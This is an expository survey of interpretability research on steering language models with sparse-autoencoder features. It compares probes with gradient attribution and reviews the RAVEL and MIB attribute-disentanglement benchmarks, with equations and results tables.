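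The theorem covers only what follows from the data, and it allows the model to be almost any smooth function. A real transformer is less flexible, and its constraints might rule out some of the alternatives. Across all text, natural activations may also vary at least slightly in every direction, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply. It does apply to the samples Guo and colleagues used. They compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most eleven. Eleven activations differ along at most ten dimensions, out of hundreds or thousands, and typically more than 99.9% of a steering edit lay outside those ten. A larger sample would lower that figure, but estimates for directions in which activations barely vary would still rest on little evidence.

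Researchers who have the model's weights can avoid the problem, because they can calculate the gradient $\nabla F$, which gives the change in output per unit change in each entry of the activation. For an edit $\boldsymbol{\delta}(\mathbf{x})$, which may differ between prompts, the average first-order effect is

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\boldsymbol{\delta}(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \nabla F(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

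This approximation is called gradient attribution, and Marks and colleagues used it to find the gender features in their classifier. It requires one backward pass through the model per prompt. In the two-coordinate example, the gradient is (0, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), so the attribution is correctly zero.

### Three reasons for a probe to mispredict

Suppose a probe reads the score $s = \mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ and has slope $\beta = \text{cov}(s, y)/\text{var}(s)$, where $y$ is the output. For an edit with average $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$, the score changes by $\mathbf{d} \cdot \bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ on average, so the probe predicts a change in output of $\rho = \beta\,(\mathbf{d} \cdot \bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}})$. Guo and colleagues split the difference between this prediction and the first-order effect into three terms. The split needs two more quantities. One is the average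 gradient, $\mathbf{g} = \mathbb{E}[\nabla F(\mathbf{x})]$. The other is the change in the whole activation that normally accompanies such a change in the score:

$$\mathbf{v} = (\mathbf{d} \cdot \bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}})\,\frac{\text{cov}(\mathbf{x}, s)}{\text{var}(s)}$$

Then

$$\rho - \phi = \underbrace{(\rho - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{g})}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(\mathbf{v} - \bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}) \cdot \mathbf{g}}_{\text{omitted variable}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\boldsymbol{\delta} - \bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}) \cdot (\nabla F - \mathbf{g})\right]}_{\text{edit–gradient covariance}}$$

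The table gives one small case for each term, with the other two terms equal to zero.

| Output | Natural activations | Edit | Probe's prediction $\rho$ | First-order effect $\phi$ | Nonzero term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^3$ | −1 or 1, equally often | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | Stein residual, −2 |
| $x_2$ | Two equal coordinates | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | Omitted variable, 1 |
| $x^2/4$ | 0 or 2, equally often | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Covariance, −0.5 |

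The Stein residual comes from curvature. A probe fits one straight line across all prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt. For example, the line through the points on $x^3$ at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The residual is zero if the output is a linear function of the activation or if the activations are Gaussian.

The omitted-variable term is the problem in the two-coordinate example. When $x_1$ rises by 1 in natural data, $x_2$ also rises by 1, so $\mathbf{v}$ is (1, 1), but the edit is only (1, 0). In a language model, the omitted variable may be another feature or the same feature at another token position.

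The covariance term matters when the size of the edit varies between prompts. Steering adds the same vector everywhere, so the term is zero. Ablation makes a larger edit where the feature is stronger, and the model may be most sensitive on those same prompts. In the last row, the edit is −2 when the activation is 2, where the gradient is 1, and there is no edit when the activation is 0, so the average first-order effect is −1. The probe's estimate is its slope of 0.5 times the average edit of −1, which is −0.5.

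In this last case, though, the probe correctly predicts the effect of ablation. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the inputs and does nothing on the others, so the average change is −0.5. The gradient overestimates the size of this change because the curve flattens on the way to zero. Gradient attribution estimates the effect of starting an edit, so its accuracy for the full edit has to be tested.

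### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues ran such tests on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a public SAE at one layer. They used eleven tasks with definite answers, such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer in standard deviations for that task. They chose candidate features with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how important each feature is for predicting this log-probability while allowing for correlations between features. They made the comparisons on separate prompts.

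For these candidates, the first-order effect of steering was typically only 3–5% of what the probe's slope implied. For the features with the steepest slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering step, while the gradient matched that effect almost perfectly. This match is a weak test, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. Ablation is harder to predict because it removes the feature's whole contribution. The table shows the results of ablating one feature at a time.

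| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe does worse than chance here partly because of the scoring. The probe reads only the last token position, so it predicts no change for the many features that fire only at earlier positions, and this counts as a wrong sign. When the researchers fitted probes to averages over all positions, this problem mostly went away, but the predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. The probes therefore predict the direction of an effect poorly, though the 17% figure makes them look worse than they are.

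The gradient also predicts the sign of an effect better than its size. Within a task, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models.

One of the tasks was to complete sentences such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the feature it ranked first raised the probability to 35.3%, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though the first edit was four times as large. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201. The researchers picked this example afterwards, using a rule that required the gradient to have done better on the task, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.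 The effects were also modest, since neither ablation changed the model's top answer, and on a similar sentence about Italy, ablating either feature moved the probability by less than one percentage point.

Comparing whole sets of features gives better evidence. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues chose up to ten features by each of several rules and ablated them on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by gradient attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 cases. They had larger average effects than the sets chosen by FDFI in 23 cases, but the average advantage over FDFI could be due to the particular choice of tasks. A feature with hardly any effect on the answer is of no use for control, though a larger effect isn't always the effect someone wants.

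### Where gradient estimates fail

The first-order effect is the first term in a series. For a feature direction $\mathbf{d}$ and a steering strength $\varepsilon$,

$$F(\mathbf{x} + \varepsilon\mathbf{d}) - F(\mathbf{x}) = \varepsilon\,\mathbf{d} \cdot \nabla F(\mathbf{x}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,\mathbf{d}^\top \nabla^2 F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d} + \dots$$

The second term grows with the square of the strength, so it eventually overtakes the first unless the model is linear in that direction. Guo and colleagues measured this by steering each FDFI candidate by the highest value it had reached on their evaluation prompts. The gradient was off by more than half of its own size for 4% to 24% of candidates, depending on the model. At five times that value, it was off by that much for 65% to 74% of them.

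Gradients also become less reliable for choosing features as the steps get larger. With small steps, choosing by gradient found the candidate with the largest steering response in all 28 combinations of model and task. With steps equal to the maximum activation, it found that candidate in 16 combinations, and at five times the maximum in only 5, where random choice would get about 3 right. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times the maximum, well beyond the range where gradients have been shown to be reliable. The only safe way to learn the effect of an edit that large is to make it and look at the result.

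A gradient can mislead simply because it doesn't account for how active a feature is. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer deceptively, removed sets of 16 SAE features, and counted how often its answer switched between "True" and "False". They chose the features in several ways, including by alignment (the dot product of the probe's direction with the feature's direction) and by the average absolute gradient of the output with respect to the feature's value.

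| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's reading three times as far as the features that were high on both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. One would expect this if the probe picks up information that the model hardly uses. The features with the highest gradients did no better, which seems to contradict the results of Guo and colleagues, but the two studies calculated different things. Gradient attribution for an ablation multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so a feature that is off gets a score of zero. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features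 by the gradient alone, which can give a high rank to a feature that is off, even though removing it does nothing. They also ignored the gradient's sign, so the effects of features in the same set may have cancelled out.

Nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False" (86 of 90 in one test with the features that ranked high on both rankings). Removing these features made the model output "False" more often regardless of the facts, but didn't make it more honest. The study covers only one layer of one model, but it shows that probes can help find causal features if researchers also consider how active the features are.

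### Input features and output features

A feature can also have a strong causal effect that its label doesn't describe. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model has read, from output features, which mainly promote particular tokens in the text it is about to write. To tell them apart, they used the logit lens, comparing each feature's direction with the model's output vectors to get a list, $L$, of the 20 tokens that matched best.

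The input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly, $T$, that are also in the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, the researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turned the feature up strongly. They took the token from $L$ that the model then ranked highest, and combined its probability $p$ with its rank $r$ among all $N$ tokens in the vocabulary:

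$$S_{\text{out}} = \left[\left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)p\right]_{\text{after}} - \left[\left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)p\right]_{\text{before}}$$

A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is practically zero. At moderate strengths, it had little effect on how the model continued "She saw a", and at a high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list contains forms of "hair". At a well-chosen strength, the model wrote a readable sentence about a girl with "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers".

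The "primary" feature did affect the model. It apparently carries the information that the current word is "primary", and the later layers respond by making likely next words, such as "school", more probable. Because the feature describes the model's input rather than its output, turning it up is the wrong way to get the model to write "primary". The same is true of a few features that score highly on both measures. For example, turning up one for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

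Such features are rare. In random samples of 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, most had a score near zero on at least one of the two measures. Features with high input scores were typically in the first half of the layers, and those with high output scores were typically in the last third. Both scores were low in the middle layers. Features there may still influence the output. Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers of Llama, and a feature there could change the topic or tone of a text without immediately promoting any of its 20 tokens. The output score will tend to miss such features.

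Output scores help with steering. Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, then kept only the features with output scores above a threshold.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.630 | 0.401 |
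| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The researchers describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is true relative to AxBench's published figures. But their own scores were already much higher than those figures before filtering, possibly because they drew different instructions or because the judge model is inconsistent. The filter itself improved the score by a factor of 1.9 on layer 20 and 1.2 on layer 31. Each concept in AxBench has only one SAE feature, so removing a feature also removed its concept from the test. The filtered score therefore covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the scores for prompting and ReFT-r1 cover all of them.

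### Do more interpretable features steer better?

If a label describes what makes a feature fire, a more accurate label needn't mean better steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 90 SAEs they had trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The SAEs had five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then predict from the description which new texts would activate it. The score was the share of correct predictions. They measured steering with AxBench's procedure on 100 features from each SAE.

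They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. It looks at every pair of SAEs and asks whether the more interpretable one also steers better. Ignoring ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable SAE was better for steering in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and close to zero or negative in the two least sparse groups, but these group figures are rough because each group had only 15 SAEs.

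Wang and colleagues then tried to select better features. Their rule turns a feature up and measures how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changes:

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\max}^{\text{after}} + \log p_{\max}^{\text{before}}$$

They ranked features by the size of this change in either direction, tested groups of features from the ranking, and kept the best group for each SAE. The table shows the average steering scores.

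| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both rules clearly help. Wang and colleagues report that the new rule improves on selection by output score by 52.52%, but that figure matches the average difference between the two rules' percentage gains over no selection. Compared directly, the new rule's scores in the table are 41%, 37% and 13% higher. Keeping the best of several tested groups also somewhat favours the new rule.

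After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So once researchers have picked features that affect the output, an SAE's interpretability score is of little or no use for predicting how well those features steer. However, the comparison is between whole SAEs, and it doesn't show whether the most accurately labeled features within one SAE steer better or worse than the others.

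### How much better selection can fix

In the truth-probe experiment, the most aligned features had less effect than the probe's direction almost entirely because of how they were selected. Removing the whole direction from the activations changed 18.1% of answers. Removing 16 well-chosen features came within a percentage point of that, but removing the 16 most aligned with the probe changed only about a third as many. The SAE contained features that could nearly match the direction's effect, but alignment was a bad way to find them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a similar problem with the usual practice of choosing the features with the highest statistical scores, and suggests that adding closely related features would help.

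Feature selection explains much less of the gap between unfiltered SAE features and prompting. The output-score filter closed about a third of that gap on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and about an eighth on layer 31. These shares are probably too high, because the filter dropped the concepts with the least promising features. A threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled across all layers. Some of the dropped concepts may have a better feature elsewhere in the same SAE, and others may have none. To find out, researchers would have to start from a list of concepts, search the whole SAE for each one, and count a concept without a working feature as a failure. Both steering studies started from features and their labels instead.

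Some of the fault lies with the SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained SAEs on a toy model in which the true directions of 22 concepts were known. By a common standard, an SAE has found a concept if one of its feature directions has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the true direction. A well-trained SAE found all 22, but two of the matching features never fired when their concept was present. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matching features never did. Ablating such a feature when the concept is present has no effect, because the feature's activation is already zero.

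Part of the explanation is that the toy model represented some pairs of concepts with exactly opposite directions, which saves space. A single SAE feature then matches both concepts in a pair, but its value can't be negative, so it fires for only one of them. Subtracting the feature's direction can still steer the other concept. The feature can therefore control a concept it doesn't detect, which is the reverse of the two-coordinate example. An audit of a public SAE for GPT-2 small found that one of seven matches was inactive, but that sample is too small to show how common the problem is in real language models.

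Better selection methods also mostly pick features with stronger effects. The change in confidence, for instance, doesn't depend on which concept the feature is supposed to represent. AxBench's score does penalize a feature that spoils the answer being scored, but it wouldn't show that the model had also become worse at arithmetic, as Phi-3 did when O'Brien and colleagues turned up its refusal feature.

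## Attributes that cannot be changed one at a time

An intervention on one attribute of a city, such as its country, often changes its other attributes too. If someone edits a model's activations so that it places Paris in Japan, the model may also start to say that Paris is in Asia, that its people speak Japanese and that it keeps Tokyo time. These side effects are easier to foresee than worse arithmetic from changing a refusal feature, which nobody would expect from the feature's label. There are at least three possible reasons why attributes change together, and a better method for finding features would help with only some of them.

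### Why attributes change together

One attribute may entail another. A city in Japan must be in Asia, though a city in Asia need not be in Japan. A model's computation need not follow this dependence. The model could store "Japan" and "Asia" separately with Tokyo and retrieve whichever one is needed, in which case someone could change either without the other. But if the model works out the continent from the country, any edit to the country before that step also changes the continent, however good the country feature is. To prevent this, an experimenter would have to edit the activations after that step or hold the continent fixed with a second edit.

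Two attributes may also be correlated without either entailing the other. For example, most Japanese-speaking cities are in Japan, but French-speaking Montreal is in Canada. Correlation mainly makes it harder to find the right feature, because a direction that seems to represent the country may partly represent the language. A better method can remove this problem by including enough cities that break the pattern, or by penalizing a feature that changes the language when it should change only the country.

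Finally, the model may store two attributes in overlapping directions. Suppose the later layers read the country and the language from a two-dimensional activation by taking its dot product with $\mathbf{r}_c = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{r}_l = (0.6, 0.8)$ respectively. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the country reading by 1 and the language reading by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) also raises the country reading by 1 but leaves the language reading unchanged, because $0.6 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0$. Such an edit exists unless the two vectors are parallel, but it has to be larger. Here it is 1.25 times as long, and for vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 it would be about seven times as long, which could take the model far from its normal states.

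An interchange intervention on a subspace has less freedom than this. If activations can vary freely, the swap transfers the other city's country reading exactly only if $\mathbf{r}_c$ lies in the subspace, and it leaves the language reading unchanged only if $\mathbf{r}_l$ is orthogonal to the subspace. Both conditions can hold only if $\mathbf{r}_c$ and $\mathbf{r}_l$ are orthogonal. Two attributes can therefore appear entangled in an interchange test even when a different kind of edit would separate them. In practice the swap needn't be exact, since it only has to change which answer the model gives.

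### How RAVEL measures separation

Huang and colleagues built the benchmark RAVEL ("Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models") to measure how well a method can change one attribute at a time. It covers 23 attributes of five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The attributes of a city are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. In the swap between Paris and Tokyo described earlier, the edit sets a continent feature at the last token of "Paris" to its value at the last token of "Tokyo". This should change the model's answer about the continent to "Asia" and leave its answer about the language as "French". The researchers make the same edit in prompts about each of Paris's other attributes and repeat the test with many pairs of cities and many wordings. They then do the same with features for the other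 five attributes.

The test data come in two versions. The Entity split contains cities that were not used to find the feature, and the Context split contains new prompt wordings. The researchers kept the entities and prompts that the model handled best, so Llama 2 7B answered 94% to 97% of the questions correctly before any edit. Most wrong answers after an edit are therefore due to the edit.

Let $A_E$ be the value of attribute $A$ for entity $E$, so that the continent of Paris is "Europe". Let $\text{II}(F_A, x, x')$ be the model's answer to prompt $x$ about $E$ after feature $F_A$ takes its value from prompt $x'$ about another entity, $E'$. If $x_A$ is a prompt that asks for attribute $A$, the first score is how often the intended change happens:

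$$\text{Cause}(A) = P\left[\text{II}(F_A, x_A, x') = A_{E'}\right]$$

The second is how often the other attributes stay the same, averaged over all $m - 1$ of them:

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{B \neq A} P\left[\text{II}(F_A, x_B, x') = B_E\right]$$

The overall score is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\right]$$

As a baseline, the researchers replaced the whole activation at the city's last token, which scored 40.5% on the Entity split and 39.5% on the Context split. These numbers look respectable for an edit that makes no attempt to separate anything, but they follow from the way the score works. The edit is the same whichever attribute is the target, so Cause and Iso, averaged over all attributes, describe the same set of answers. Let $t$ be the share of answers that match Tokyo and $k$ the share that still match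 Paris. Where the two cities differ, no answer can match both, so if a share $g$ of the answers match neither,

$$\text{Disentangle} = \frac{t + k}{2} = \frac{1 - g}{2} \leq 50\%$$

A score of 40% then means that about a fifth of the answers were wrong for both cities. That is plausible because the edit affects one token position at one layer, and the model may already have passed some information about Paris to other positions. The true share may be somewhat higher, since pairs of cities that share an attribute would raise the score.

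An edit with no effect scores higher than one that replaces everything. With no effect, the Cause score is near zero and the Iso score equals the model's normal accuracy of about 95%, so the average is roughly 48%. An average much below 50% is therefore no evidence that a method can separate attributes, and an average slightly above 50% is weak evidence.

### Training a subspace to change one attribute

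Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the feature by trying out interventions. It starts with $k$ random directions of length one, all at right angles to one another, which form the rows of a matrix $W$. The intervention swaps the part of the activation that lies in the subspace they span:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + W^\top W\,(\mathbf{x}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{x})$$

With $k = 1$, this is the interchange formula for a single direction. DAS makes the swap, runs the rest of the model, and checks how much probability the model gives to the desired answer. Gradient descent then adjusts $W$, leaving the model's own weights alone, to reduce the loss

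$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} = -\log p\left(A_{E'} \mid x_A, \text{swap}\right)$$

Nothing in this loss discourages side effects. If swapping the language along with the continent makes "Asia" more likely, DAS will do so. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, or MDAS, which also rewards the model for keeping its original answers to the other questions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDAS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \log p\left(B_E \mid x_B, \text{swap}\right)$$

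Both methods have a large advantage over an SAE, whose training never involves the attributes. They can also use many dimensions. The subspaces tested had 32 to 2,048 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, and the larger ones scored best for most attributes. A search this flexible may find a subspace that changes the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, so a high score is better evidence of what an edit can achieve than of how the model works.

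### The first results, from 2024

The table shows the average scores for Llama 2 7B. The masking methods choose neurons (here, single entries of the activation) instead of a subspace. The adversarial probe finds the directions from which a linear classifier can predict the attribute.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
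| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Mask with the multi-task loss | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE scored about as well as doing nothing would. For cities, it had an Iso score of 81.9 and a Cause score of 23.7 on new entities. Its language feature changed the language in only 5% of cases. But this was an early SAE with 16,384 features, and the researchers chose its features with a linear classifier, which picks features that detect an attribute, not necessarily ones that change it. The result is therefore weak evidence of what current SAEs can do with better feature selection.

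Even MDAS was far from complete control. The next table breaks down its results on new cities and compares them with those of DAS.

| Attribute | Cause, DAS | Iso, DAS | Cause, MDAS | Iso, MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
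| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

The average Iso score rose from 51 to 90, so most of the side effects under DAS came from its loss rather than from a limit of the model. But the average Cause score fell from 73 to 57, so MDAS avoided some side effects by making the intended change less often. This effect was much stronger with new verbs, where MDAS features left other attributes alone in 90% of cases but changed the intended one in only 9%, for an average score just under 50.

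The country attribute has the lowest Iso score under both methods. This fits entailment, since the country determines the continent and strongly constrains the language and time zone. But correlation or overlap would lead to a similar result, so the low score doesn't show that the model works out those attributes from the country.

### Pairs that resisted separation

Huang and colleagues also measured how often changing one city attribute changed each of the others. For example, using DAS to edit a city's continent changed its time zone 62% of the time. This may be partly because time zones have names such as "Asia/Shanghai", so a feature that makes the model write "Asia" will affect both attributes.

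MDAS removed most of these effects and could separate language from continent, but it couldn't fully separate country from language or latitude from longitude. The other four supervised methods (the adversarial probe, both kinds of mask, and DAS) also had difficulty with these pairs.

Correlation is a plausible explanation for country and language, but a poor one for latitude and longitude. Neither latitude nor longitude entails the other, and they are less correlated than country and continent or country and time zone. But both are numbers with the same set of possible answers, so the model may use some of the same directions to represent them, though nobody has tested this. The agreement between the five methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all swap neurons or linear subspaces at a single token position and layer. Another kind of edit, or an edit at another position, might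 separate a pair that these methods couldn't.

The results depend heavily on the layer. In the early layers, the features that MDAS found for the country didn't work on new cities. By layer 8 of 32, they changed the country fairly often, but the Iso score was only about 0.5. It rose to about 0.8 by layer 16, where the overall score was highest. Apparently the model separates the attributes as it processes the city's name, so an experiment at layer 8 could find entanglement that is mostly gone eight layers later.

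### Later results with sparse autoencoders

Public SAEs for GPT-2 small had similar trouble with a simpler task. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tried to change the country the model assigns to a city without changing the continent, and vice versa. They used DAS as the reference for what a supervised method could achieve. SAE features worked no better than neurons. Replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions also damaged the model's knowledge of the cities, even with no features changed.

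*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes a version of RAVEL on which SAEs score much higher. It trains a binary mask to select which feature values to transfer from Tokyo to Paris, based on how the features affect the answers rather than on a classifier. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this version on a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B and found scores of 0.706 overall and 0.676 for Cause, which implies an Iso score of about 0.74. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports nearly the same scores for SAEs trained on the same layer, with 0.717 overall, 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Iso.

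The SAE scores of 0.49 in 2024 and 0.71 in 2026 can't be compared directly, because they come from different models and the learned mask uses information about the correct answers that the 2024 SAE didn't have. They therefore don't show that SAEs improved or overtook MDAS. In the later results, a suitable set of SAE features changed the intended attribute in about two thirds of cases and left other attributes alone in about three quarters. This is clearly better than doing nothing, but it still leaves many side effects.

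The score is also stable, with a standard deviation of only 0.001 when Chanin repeated the evaluation five times with different random seeds. But Chanin couldn't check whether a higher score means that an SAE has found truer features, because that requires synthetic activations with known features, and RAVEL works only with a real language model.

SAEs often split a concept over several features, or have a general feature that stays off when a more specific one fires. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a training penalty that made both problems less common in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but the RAVEL score stayed about the same as for ordinary SAEs. These problems therefore probably aren't the main reason attributes are entangled, at least in that model.

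### How far MIB shows that attributes separate

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for several kinds of interpretability method, provides the most direct evidence that attributes can be separated. One of its tasks tests edits to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities. In half of the test cases, the question is about the attribute that the edit should change, and in the other half it is about a different one. The score is the share of correct answers across both halves. DAS is trained on both kinds of case here, which makes it similar to MDAS.

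Mueller and colleagues conclude that the attributes can generally be located and separated, though the evidence is weaker for Llama. But they didn't report how well an arbitrary edit would do. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) added that comparison by swapping a random subspace with as many dimensions as the one DAS used. The table gives each method's score at its best layer.

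| Method | Continent, Gemma | Country, Gemma | Language, Gemma | Continent, Llama | Country, Llama | Language, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |

A random subspace scores more than half because it barely changes the answers, and the correct answer stays the same in half of the cases. It scores higher for continents, as one would expect if about a quarter of the city pairs are on the same continent. The SAE features score between 0 and 10 points above the random subspace, and DAS scores between 13 and 23 points above it. For language in Llama, the SAE features do no better than the random subspace.

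DAS gets more than halfway from the floor to a perfect score for continent, but only about a third of the way or less for country and language. So attributes can be partly separated, some much more than others. The scores might improve with more tuning, because Mueller and colleagues didn't search thoroughly for the best settings of any method. But Muratore and Mathis tried a related method that learns a subspace from the model's own answers, and it scored below DAS for all three attributes in both models.

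A mask over neurons clearly outperformed a mask over SAE features in four of the six columns and was within a point of it in the other two. The SAE's supposedly cleaner features therefore gave no overall advantage in separating these attributes, which agrees with the result for GPT-2 small.

### What an average score can hide

A middling score can mean that a feature works fairly well for every city, or that it works very well for some and not at all for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for distinguishing these cases. It treats every prompt as a point, connects two points if the interchange gives the correct answer in both directions, and then searches for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.

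The researchers used this method to examine an MDAS subspace for language in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B. They had trained the subspace with five times as many examples about language as about the other attributes, yet swapping it produced the correct answer in only 14.3% of held-out cases. About 10% of all pairs were connected. English-speaking cities formed one clear group and Spanish-speaking cities formed another, and swaps within each group were about 98% accurate. The rest formed a mixed group in which swaps mostly failed.

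Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS isolated the language attribute partly by collapsing its representation into a few coarse clusters. In their view, the subspace still distinguishes the largest language groups but has lost the detail needed to swap one language for another.

A simpler possibility is that the subspace hardly affects the language at all. Swapping the language between two Spanish-speaking cities should leave the answer as "Spanish", so an edit that did nothing would always pass this test, but it would fail for almost every pair with different languages. This would produce one group for each language, with the largest groups easiest to find. In the MIB data for the same model, the random subspace's score suggests that roughly one pair of cities in eight shares a language. The datasets aren't identical, but an accuracy of 14.3% is close to what an edit with no effect would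 achieve.

Under either explanation, MDAS can satisfy the part of its loss that protects other attributes by losing much of its control over the intended one. The 2024 results for Llama 2 had already suggested this. On new wordings, the DAS feature for language scored 54 on Cause and 28 on Iso, while the MDAS feature scored 20 and 90. The MDAS feature had a much better average but changed the language less than half as often. Researchers should therefore report Cause and Iso separately, along with the score of an edit that does nothing.

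### When a side effect is the right answer

All of these scores rest on the assumption that an intervention should change one attribute and leave the others unchanged. *SAEBench* gives the example of making a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which presents a new type of SAE, uses the same example and describes changing the language to Japanese as incorrect.

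If an edit places Paris in Japan, it is unclear whether people there should still speak French. They would presumably speak Japanese if the city had always been in Japan, but most of them would go on speaking French if Japan took it over tomorrow. The prompt doesn't specify which of these situations the edit is meant to represent. The continent is a simpler case. A model that places Paris in both Japan and Europe gives contradictory answers, and RAVEL counts this as correct.

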